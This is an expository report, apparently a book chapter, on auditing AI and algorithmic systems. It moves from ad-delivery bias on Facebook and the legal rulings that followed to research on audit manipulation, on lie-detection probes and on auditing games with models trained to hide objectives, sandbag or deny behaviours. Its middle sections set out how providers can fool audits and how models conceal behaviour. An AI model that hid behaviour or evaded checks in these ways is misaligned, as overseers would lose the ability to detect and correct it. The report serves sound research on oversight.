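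Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic job adverts and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher adverts, according to the group's press release, which Ekklesia published. In the Netherlands, women made up 97% of the audience for a receptionist advert. The pattern varied by country. In India, women made up only 39% of the audience for the psychologist advert, according to a CNN report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

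The neutral wording and pictures matter because an advert's design can itself attract one sex more than the other. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a similar test on Facebook and Google in five European countries. Its adverts used the masculine form of each job title and a picture related to the work, so the software or the users could have reacted to the wording and picture as well as to the job.

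Even with a neutral advert, the cause of the skew is hard to identify. More men than women train as mechanics, and perhaps more men click on adverts for mechanics. The software could then turn a small difference in clicking into a large difference in who sees the advert. If it predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, and always picks the people most likely to click, it will show the advert only to men, even though women would click three-quarters as often. Global Witness worried that Facebook was exaggerating existing inequality in this way, but it would have needed to know how often men and women click when both are shown the advert to measure this.

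A tighter comparison can rule out one of these explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reports that researchers at the University of Southern California compared adverts for jobs that required the same qualifications. The adverts in each comparison reached different mixes of men and women, but the mixes should have been similar if Facebook were only matching people to jobs they could do.

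Meta, Facebook's owner, told Global Witness in 2023 that it did not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. But Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. Facebook's own software had produced the skew, so Meta's reply did not address the complaint.

### The Dutch and French rulings

In June 2023 Global Witness and local women's rights organisations complained about Meta to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and to France's Défenseur des droits, the public bodies that handle discrimination complaints in the two countries. Both bodies decided against Meta in 2025.

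The Dutch institute ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, so the complainants did not have to show that anyone at Meta intended it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented them, the outside test was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut and did not. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it was doing so.

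This reasoning largely removes the usual weakness of an outside test. Global Witness could not explain why the software favoured one sex, and Facebook had not answered when the group asked in 2021. Under the Dutch ruling, the missing explanation counted against Meta, which had the records and engineers to provide it. During the case, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on gender but did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

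The test had also found that some age groups saw the adverts more than others, but the institute did not accept the complainants' allegation of age discrimination, their lawyer told Anadolu Agency.

The French rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, calling Facebook's system indirect discrimination based on sex. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

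Neither decision forces Meta to change its software. The French measures are recommendations, and the rulings of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights are not legally binding. The institute has argued against making them binding, because companies would then bring more lawyers and contest more formalities, which would hurt the many people who complain without a lawyer. In the United States, by contrast, the Justice Department sued Meta over the delivery of housing adverts, and Meta settled and agreed to build a new system under court oversight. Global Witness notes that the settlement covers only housing adverts and only American users.

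### Limits of an outside test

An auditor can run these tests without asking the company first, which is their main practical advantage. She also examines the product people actually use, which may differ from a version the company prepares for inspection. But Raji and Buolamwini warn that auditors who use a product in ways its maker does not advertise may breach the terms of service or the American law against computer misuse. The Gender Shades researchers avoided much of this risk by sending photographs through the interface that the companies offered to software developers.

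Auditors can also measure only what they can see. Global Witness could compare the audiences for its adverts by sex and age, but not by ethnicity or religion. The complainants' lawyer suspected that these mattered too but could not check. Auditors also cannot assume that a result holds for cases they did not test, as the psychologist advert in India illustrates.

Finding the cause is usually harder still. Gender Shades showed that IBM's software failed on darker-skinned women, but an outsider could not tell from the errors whether IBM had trained it on too few such faces or had made some other mistake. An engineer needs to know the cause to fix the fault, though a regulator may not need it to decide whether the product is fit for sale.

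Results from outside tests also go out of date quickly. By August 2018, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was less than a tenth of the 20.8% measured earlier. A favourable result can go out of date just as fast, and a company has less reason to announce that its product has got worse. Repeating the test would catch an honest company's mistakes, but a dishonest company can provably build a system that fools outside tests.

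## Theory and experiments on how much access an auditor needs

A company that can tell which questions come from the auditor can fool an outside test by answering those questions fairly while treating its ordinary users as before. Current practice requires regulators to announce an audit in advance, which makes this easier, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

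Meta has already done something similar, according to a Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of adverts for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam adverts it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not started screening adverts systematically.

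### How few answers a company has to change

Fairness audits often measure the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a tool that only outputs yes or no, this is one group's selection rate minus the other's.

Suppose the auditor sends the invented hiring tool 200 men's CVs and 200 women's. The tool recommends 52 of the men (26%) and 40 of the women (20%), so the gap is 0.06. If the standard allows a gap of up to 0.05, the tool fails. But the company can make it pass by changing only two of the women's rejections to recommendations, which raises the women's rate to 21% and reduces the gap to 0.05.

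Godinot and colleagues give the general rule:

$$m \geq (|d| - \varepsilon) \times n_{\min}$$

Here m is the number of answers the company has to change, d is the true gap, ε is the largest gap the standard allows, and n_min is the size of the smaller group. Each changed answer moves the selection rate by 1/200 in a group of 200, but by 1/40 in a group of 40, so one changed answer would have been enough if the auditor had sent only 40 women's CVs.

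The auditor can add check questions to which she already knows the tool's real answer, perhaps because she submitted the same CVs earlier as an ordinary customer. She catches the company if it changes any of those answers. But suppose the company changes two of the 400 answers, five of the questions are checks, and the company has a one-in-five chance of recognising each check. By Godinot and colleagues' formula, she would then catch the company only about 2% of the time. Fifty check questions would raise that to about 18%.

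### Reference data and hidden questions

An auditor can also compare the tool's answers with her own reference data, such as CVs that experienced recruiters have judged. If the answers differ too much from the recruiters' judgements, she suspects tampering.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an auditor can't reliably detect dishonest answers by comparing them with her reference data if the company knows that data. The auditor accepts a set of answers as honest if it agrees well enough with her data, and as fair if it shows no gap between groups. At least one set of answers must meet both conditions, since otherwise she could have failed the company without asking it anything. A company that knows her data can work out such a set and submit it, whatever its tool does.

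The auditor therefore has to keep her reference data private, which rules out public benchmarks. The company then has to guess, and its best strategy is to remove the gap by changing as few answers as possible. Engineers solve the same problem when they repair an unfair model, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that a company can therefore use published repair methods to cheat.

Researchers used census records and photographs of celebrities to test how much a company could hide from an auditor who held private data. The hidden gaps ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, the company could hide nothing once the auditor had enough labelled photographs. Some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 examples when the task was to predict from census records whether a person had a job.

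The difference comes from how hard the tasks are. Honest models make few mistakes about smiles, so an auditor can treat even a few odd answers as suspicious. Honest models make many more mistakes about employment, which makes tampering harder to detect. A hiring tool is probably closer to the employment case, because recruiters themselves disagree about who is a good candidate.

Another defence is to hide from the company which answers the auditor examines. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol in which the auditor and the company agree on a large pool of CVs. The company runs its tool on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then picks some CVs at random and fetches only those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. Each lookup took less than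 four seconds, even with the largest database they timed.

Suppose the pool has 2,000 CVs, half of them from women, and a gap of 0.06. The company could reduce the gap to 0.05 by changing ten answers, the same share of the total as two in 400. But the auditor's random selection will differ a little from the pool, and about half the time its gap will still be above 0.05. To pass reliably, the company has to change many more answers, and each change increases the chance that a check question will reveal the manipulation. In simulations with data on credit, reoffending and hate speech, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

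The improvement may be smaller in practice. The number of changes that Godinot and colleagues calculated would be enough for the company to pass reliably, but a clever company might manage with fewer. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check questions. The company also still knows that the pool is for an audit, so it could run a model on the whole pool that is fairer than the one it sells, and only the check questions would expose that.

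### Replaced models and misleading explanations

A company can also answer truthfully during the audit and replace the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* They assumed the auditor can repeat her questions at any time, so the new model has to answer them as the old one did, but the company can change how it treats anyone those questions don't cover.

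How much freedom this leaves depends on the model. With a simple scoring formula that uses a few factors, the treatment of other CVs can hardly change without also changing some of the audited answers. A model flexible enough to fit any data can treat the other CVs differently and still give the same audited answers. If the auditor has checked 10% of the men's CVs and 10% of the women's, the overall parity gap of such a model could still shift by as much as 1.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Godinot and colleagues proved that, with a model this flexible, no method of choosing the questions gives a better guarantee than choosing them at random.

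The experiments on three datasets fitted the theory, and more flexible models were generally harder to audit. All of this describes the worst case, in which a company uses all the freedom it has. That is unlikely, because the company also needs its model to pick good employees.

An auditor who asks a company to explain its model may be given a simpler one, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the real model and that a person can read. If the simple model has a smaller gap between groups than the real one, it makes the company look fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Washing The Unwashable* that nobody can completely rule out fairwashing while the real model is unfair. Even an honest company's simple model will be an imperfect copy and may have a smaller gap by accident, so a smaller gap alone does not prove dishonesty.

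They propose comparing the explanation with the decisions that users received, one group at a time. A fairwashed explanation has to make opposite mistakes about the two groups, for instance by accepting women whom the real model rejected and rejecting men whom it accepted, whereas an honest one tends to make similar mistakes about both. In their tests, a company that knew about this method and tried to evade it could not get the explanation's gap below 10%.

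All these defences rely on evidence that the company cannot tailor to the audit, such as private labels, answers the auditor obtained as a customer, or users' own records. An undercover audit, such as Global Witness's test of Facebook, collects such evidence by default.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit even when the company is honest. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. She can easily miss a failure that happens only after an odd string of characters or a secret trigger phrase. With white-box access, she can search much more efficiently by calculating which small change to the input moves the model furthest towards a failure, making that change and repeating the calculation.

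She can also train the model a little further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may therefore still be able to carry them out if someone retrains it.

With black-box access, an auditor also has difficulty knowing which part of a product they are testing. When a chatbot refuses a request, either the model or a filter around it may be responsible, and someone who steals the model can run it without the filter. Asking the chatbot why it refused helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

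Companies object that deeper access puts their trade secrets at risk. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. They are somewhat suspicious of companies' arguments for less access, and call one of Google's claims unsubstantiated. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

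Cen and Alur think an auditor's access should depend on what the auditor is trying to establish. They compare four things a company could share: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure before training, and the trained model. Two developers can use the same data, procedure or structure and still end up with models that behave quite differently, so only the trained model gives firm evidence about the system people will use.

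In *Auditing AI* (2023), Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car holds up without anyone inspecting each component. They consider black-box testing more than enough in many cases. It reveals few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer rebuilds the model.

Cen and Alur nevertheless treat black-box access as a minimum, because an auditor cannot learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully. Around 2017, for example, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked the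 company years earlier to justify it.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test to work out how much more than black-box access it needs. The auditor expresses the rule as a numerical limit, such as a parity gap of at most 0.05. She decides how often she is willing to accuse a compliant company by mistake, then works out what evidence she needs. This gets harder with many rules, because each test adds another chance of a false accusation. If she tests a compliant company against 20 independent rules and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, she has a 64% chance of making at least one false accusation.

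The auditor also has to decide whether to presume compliance or a violation. Presuming compliance gives the company an incentive to hand over as little as possible, because weak evidence leaves the presumption in place, whereas presuming a violation gives it a reason to open its records. The Dutch ruling put Meta in much the same position as a company presumed to be in violation.

Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company cannot recognise the auditor's questions. They do list manipulation among the problems they leave for later work.

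Otherwise the two positions are fairly close, and differ mainly in the kind of failure they concern. An auditor can estimate a selection rate from a reasonable number of outputs because it is an average. But a secret trigger might affect one input in a billion, and she could send queries for years without finding it.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They gave simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and computing power and compared the results. Their method has seven steps:

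1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as a model's parity gap.
2. Choose how to score the auditor, for example by the average distance between her estimates and the true gaps.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces her estimate.
4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
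6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves through the combinations that score the same.

A level curve connects combinations of access and queries that produce equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map connects places at the same height. If an auditor does equally well with 100 queries and no internals as with 40 queries and one layer of internals, both combinations lie on the same curve, and she can make up for the missing layer with 60 more queries. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

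Access in these experiments ranged from the model's answer alone, to its raw score or word probabilities, to its hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results between input and answer. The experiments measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the parity gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
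| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

For estimating the parity gap, data and computing power mattered more than access. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

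The benefit of computing power may come partly from the method. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, whereas an ordinary auditor can subtract one selection rate from the other with almost no computing. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound, since another method might do better with the same resources.

In the manipulated-answers task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers chose a substitute input that was as similar as possible to the real one but to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had to decide whether each response was genuine.

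Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe saw only the model's answers, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Yes and no are both plausible answers to most queries, so a single answer does not reveal that someone has swapped it. Access to the model's raw score raised the average by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, perhaps because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. With all of these, the probe still averaged only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

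An auditor who held the model's weights would not need a probe for this, because she could run the query herself and compare the answers, as long as she knew that her copy was the deployed model. The experiment is closer to an audit in which the company runs the model and reports the internals. A more determined company could try to fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake than one answer.

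To study lies, the researchers used an existing collection of conversations in which language models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

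The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma using only the text of the reply, but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which more data could make up for a lack of access to internals. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model may be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies missing from their training data, such as a model claiming not to know an answer when the person asking has announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about chance. More data often made performance on these unfamiliar lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would not help with a model that lies for another reason.

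Even a probe that scores 0.98 can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. It might, for example, catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, then among 100,000 replies the probe would catch 90 of the 100 lies and flag nearly 5,000 honest replies.

These results also test only part of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access. The probes could read hidden layers, but the experiments did not involve retraining a model or using its internals to search for inputs that would make it fail, which are two of the main reasons they give for wanting such access.

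### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the game as evidence about access, because a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded and the team that could only send queries did not. But one game with four teams cannot show whether the weights or the data made the difference, or whether the unsuccessful team was less skilled or less lucky.

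*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an auditing game about models that deliberately perform badly on tests. The game had ten planted models and only one team of auditors, so the researchers could not estimate how often such an audit would succeed. Several methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

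In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of small numbers by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. In each investigation, the agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

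With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a black-box tool in which a second AI wrote many varied pieces of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, and one meant to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Internals did help with some of the models that had learned from documents, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%.

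This apparent evidence against white-box access depends heavily on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but still did not help the agent, which used them too little, could not pick out the relevant results, or failed to turn them into a good guess. A human expert might get more out of the same tools. The best black-box tool also has to send the model raw text, which a normal chat window does not allow, so two auditors with "black-box access" could have quite different chances of success.

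How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered even more than the tool. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. The tool lost most of its advantage on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

### From test models to real audits

In both theory and experiment, an auditor can measure a parity gap from outputs alone if she has enough of them and they are genuine, but she cannot tell from the outputs alone whether they are genuine. To address this, the theorists propose private reference answers, while Goyal and colleagues' probes relied on the model's internals. The experiments gave the probes no check questions, so they do not show which remedy is more effective for the effort it takes.

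The classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers, so the researchers could train more than a thousand of them, measure each one's true gap and use the results to train the probe. An auditor of a real hiring tool usually has one model and doesn't know its true gap. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in controlled settings, who can then pass on general lessons, and they warn that three tasks do not represent all audits.

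Researchers can count how many planted flaws an auditor misses because they know what they planted, but real flaws may arise in other ways. The falling scores on new kinds of lies and the uneven results in *AuditBench* suggest that this difference matters a great deal. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model cannot use a 58% success rate from a game to estimate how likely she is to have missed something.

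Games also focus on flaws inside the model, but some of the most harmful ones lie elsewhere. For example, an auditor would not have learned from the weights of the American health-care program that cost was the wrong target.

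## Case studies that follow a system through design and use

An auditor can look for flaws outside the model by following a system from the decision to build it to the moment somebody acts on its output. This requires interviews, documents and internal records that outsiders rarely get, so the best-known plan for such an audit is designed for a company's own staff.

### An internal audit in five stages

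*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji wrote with eight researchers at Google, divides an audit into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates each stage with two invented clients of a software firm. One wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

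During scoping, the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could harm, while interacting with the software as little as possible. They write a social impact assessment of the planned use and, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups, an ethical review. The product team hands over its plans and confirms which principles it claims to follow.

Mapping means finding out who decides what. The auditors interview engineers and managers, list everyone involved, draw a diagram of the system and read records of earlier versions. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists how a product could fail and the consequences of each failure. A false alarm from the abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth can do much less damage, but it would exclude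 people who smile differently, including some autistic people.

The auditors then collect the documents that the product team should have written, such as datasheets and model cards (short descriptions of what a model is for and how well it performs). If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. In the testing stage, they try to make the system fail in the ways they listed earlier, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.

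In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. They also compile a design history file so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. The photo booth would probably go ahead with more varied training data and an opt-in screen, while the company might cancel the abuse tool.

The paper explains how such an audit would run, but because both clients are invented, it provides no evidence that the audit works. It also leaves open how close the error rates for different groups have to be.

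### Seven steps at a Barcelona employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a real recruitment process from the vacancy to the employer. Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service, uses TalentClue, a commercial search platform, to find candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy and records how far the candidate got.

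| Step | What happens | What the agency does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends the job description, requirements and pay | Whether the requirements shut out a group, since it has no procedure for checking them |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the description into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
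| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | How the matching works, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the profiles that fit | Whom the search left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates by hand | The reasons for each choice |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Most of what happens after the handover |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor who compared only these two figures would have called the process fair. The shortlisting rates are less reassuring:

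| | Women shortlisted (%) | Men shortlisted (%) | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.79 |
| Pay over €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4 | 13.3 | 0.77 |

An employment agency can place equal numbers of women and men while sending the women to part-time jobs at €14,000 and the men to full-time jobs at €20,000. Something like this seems to have happened in Barcelona, where the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in badly paid sectors can't fully explain it.

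The pay gap already exists among the matches, so it must arise in the first five steps. Other disparities appear later, when the analyst turns the matches into a shortlist. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of shortlisted ones. Their share also fell in three other sectors, by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points. It rose by 4.9 points in healthcare, where women were already the majority, and did not clearly change in the other fifteen sectors.

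The cause of the gap between women and men is much less clear. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did. Analysts may have passed over women, or TalentClue may have ranked women lower, making analysts less likely to notice them. Galdón-Clavell could not separate these explanations, and she had no data on skills or experience. Education may account for part of the gap. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications at rates 40% to 42% below those of high-school graduates, and women were the majority in several of the higher categories. A preference against overqualified candidates would therefore disadvantage women even if no one considered their sex.

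An auditor who tested only the TalentClue software, perhaps with pairs of profiles that were identical except for sex, would have covered steps 4 and 5. Such an audit could have cleared the software without examining the analysts' search terms, filters and shortlists.

Galdón-Clavell instead compares her audit with a check of overall hiring rates. That comparison supports breaking the results down as much as following the whole process, because anyone with shortlisting rates for each kind of job could have found the gaps by pay and hours. Following the process also showed at which step women drop out and how little the agency records, which matters for anyone who wants to fix the problem.

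Some of the other findings are shaky. No candidate was over 55, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but whoever prepared the data may have cut it off there. Only 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates led to a shortlist, compared with 11.89% for men. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate one would expect only one or two out of 285. The paper also gives a forwarding rate of 0.077% for a group of 242 candidates from outside the EU, which works out at less than one person.

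The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, from about 18% to 9%, as competition for each job probably grew. Halving both rates would alone have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved as well, though nobody has documented a change that would explain the improvement.

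### From a probability to a risk category

Centennial College in Ontario uses an early warning system to predict which new students will not complete their programme, so that advisers can offer them support. The system has a faulty step after the model has run. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system from the college's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, then tested the replica on 15,461 students.

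The model gives each student a probability of success. The system then ranks the students and labels the bottom 23% high risk, the next 27% medium risk and the top half low risk.

The model's errors depend strongly on age. It wrongly predicted success for 61% of domestic students aged 36 to 40 who did not complete their programme, compared with 20% of those aged 19 to 20. It made the opposite mistake more often with the younger group, predicting failure for 21% of those who went on to succeed. Older students in trouble are therefore less likely to get help, while advisers spend time on younger students who are doing fine.

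The categories also put a student with a 41% chance of success and one with an 80% chance in the same medium-risk group, so both get the same help. The quota means that 23% of students are labeled high risk even in a year when nearly everyone will finish. Staff read "medium risk" as a moderate need for support, but the model's probabilities are least reliable in this category, so the label may only reflect an uncertain prediction.

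McConvey and colleagues argue that the sorting also widens the gaps between groups, but their evidence for this is weaker. The gap between men and women in the high-risk category grew modestly, from 36% to 40%. For international students, they compare the rate of high-risk labels with the model's accuracy, which is a different quantity.

The model's target is also doubtful, because the college counts students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful and treats them as needing support, just like those who fail. This resembles the American health-care program that used cost as a stand-in for need. Much of the model's predictive power came from facts about the student's programme, such as its length, so the college might do nearly as well by offering help to everyone on certain programmes.

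The researchers had no data on who received help or whether it worked, but they still knew far more than many colleges know about software they buy. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes institutions that cannot see or ask why a vendor's model gave a student a certain score, and cannot change the model. Any fairness correction they apply afterwards can only add students to the advisers' list or remove them from it.

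### Interviewing everyone involved

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outsiders to assess AI systems, relying heavily on interviews. They call it "assurance" because they want it to continue throughout a system's life and help the organisation improve.

The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and the people the system affects. She asks them about every stage, from deciding to use AI to monitoring the finished product, and collects data, code and documents. She then grades each topic on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for the results. In her report, she gives the whole system one of four grades, the first of which means she did not get enough access to judge.

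The researchers tried this on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. One of the four employees they interviewed said the business had been eager to show it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the project was technically feasible, and the team had not properly consulted the tool's intended users. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed any of this.

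The second case was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The researchers spoke to seven people. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The same person wanted to know how the tool would affect people in need of housing but could not find out.

These pilots tested only part of the procedure. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they could not check what interviewees told them. This arguably deserves the grade for insufficient access on their own scale. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and they had used the first pilot to write the grading scheme.

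Six experts in auditing and governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy to learn, but this is fairly weak evidence because none of them had used it. One found it too general, and another thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such a review.

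### Reviews of public agencies

A state auditor depends less on voluntary participation. The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, drew one up with many government bodies for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It then applied the list to nine algorithms in use, chosen partly for their risk and their effect on the public. Only three met every requirement, according to the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

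Many of the faults were in the organisations that used the software. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs without agreeing who was responsible for what, and it could not verify for itself that the algorithm worked correctly. An outside tester might have found that the software rejected too many photographs of darker-skinned people, but not that the office had no way to detect this itself.

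An algorithm could pass the audit even if its use was high-stakes. The three that passed included the system that helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's accompanying press statement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The auditors also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse.

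The responsible state secretary acted at once, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The nine algorithms it audited are also a small share of those the government uses. By 2024 the court had found 70 Dutch government departments and agencies using AI (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

Amsterdam's experience shows why an audit should continue after launch. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for further investigation. It used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it flagged, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register. Tests revealed bias, and the city revised the model. But some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the project, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism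 Fund. An internal audit that ended before launch would probably have approved the revised version.

Outsiders could examine this failure because Amsterdam disclosed data from the pilot and several versions of the model after a public records request. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported the results in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. Few private companies would have to answer such a request.

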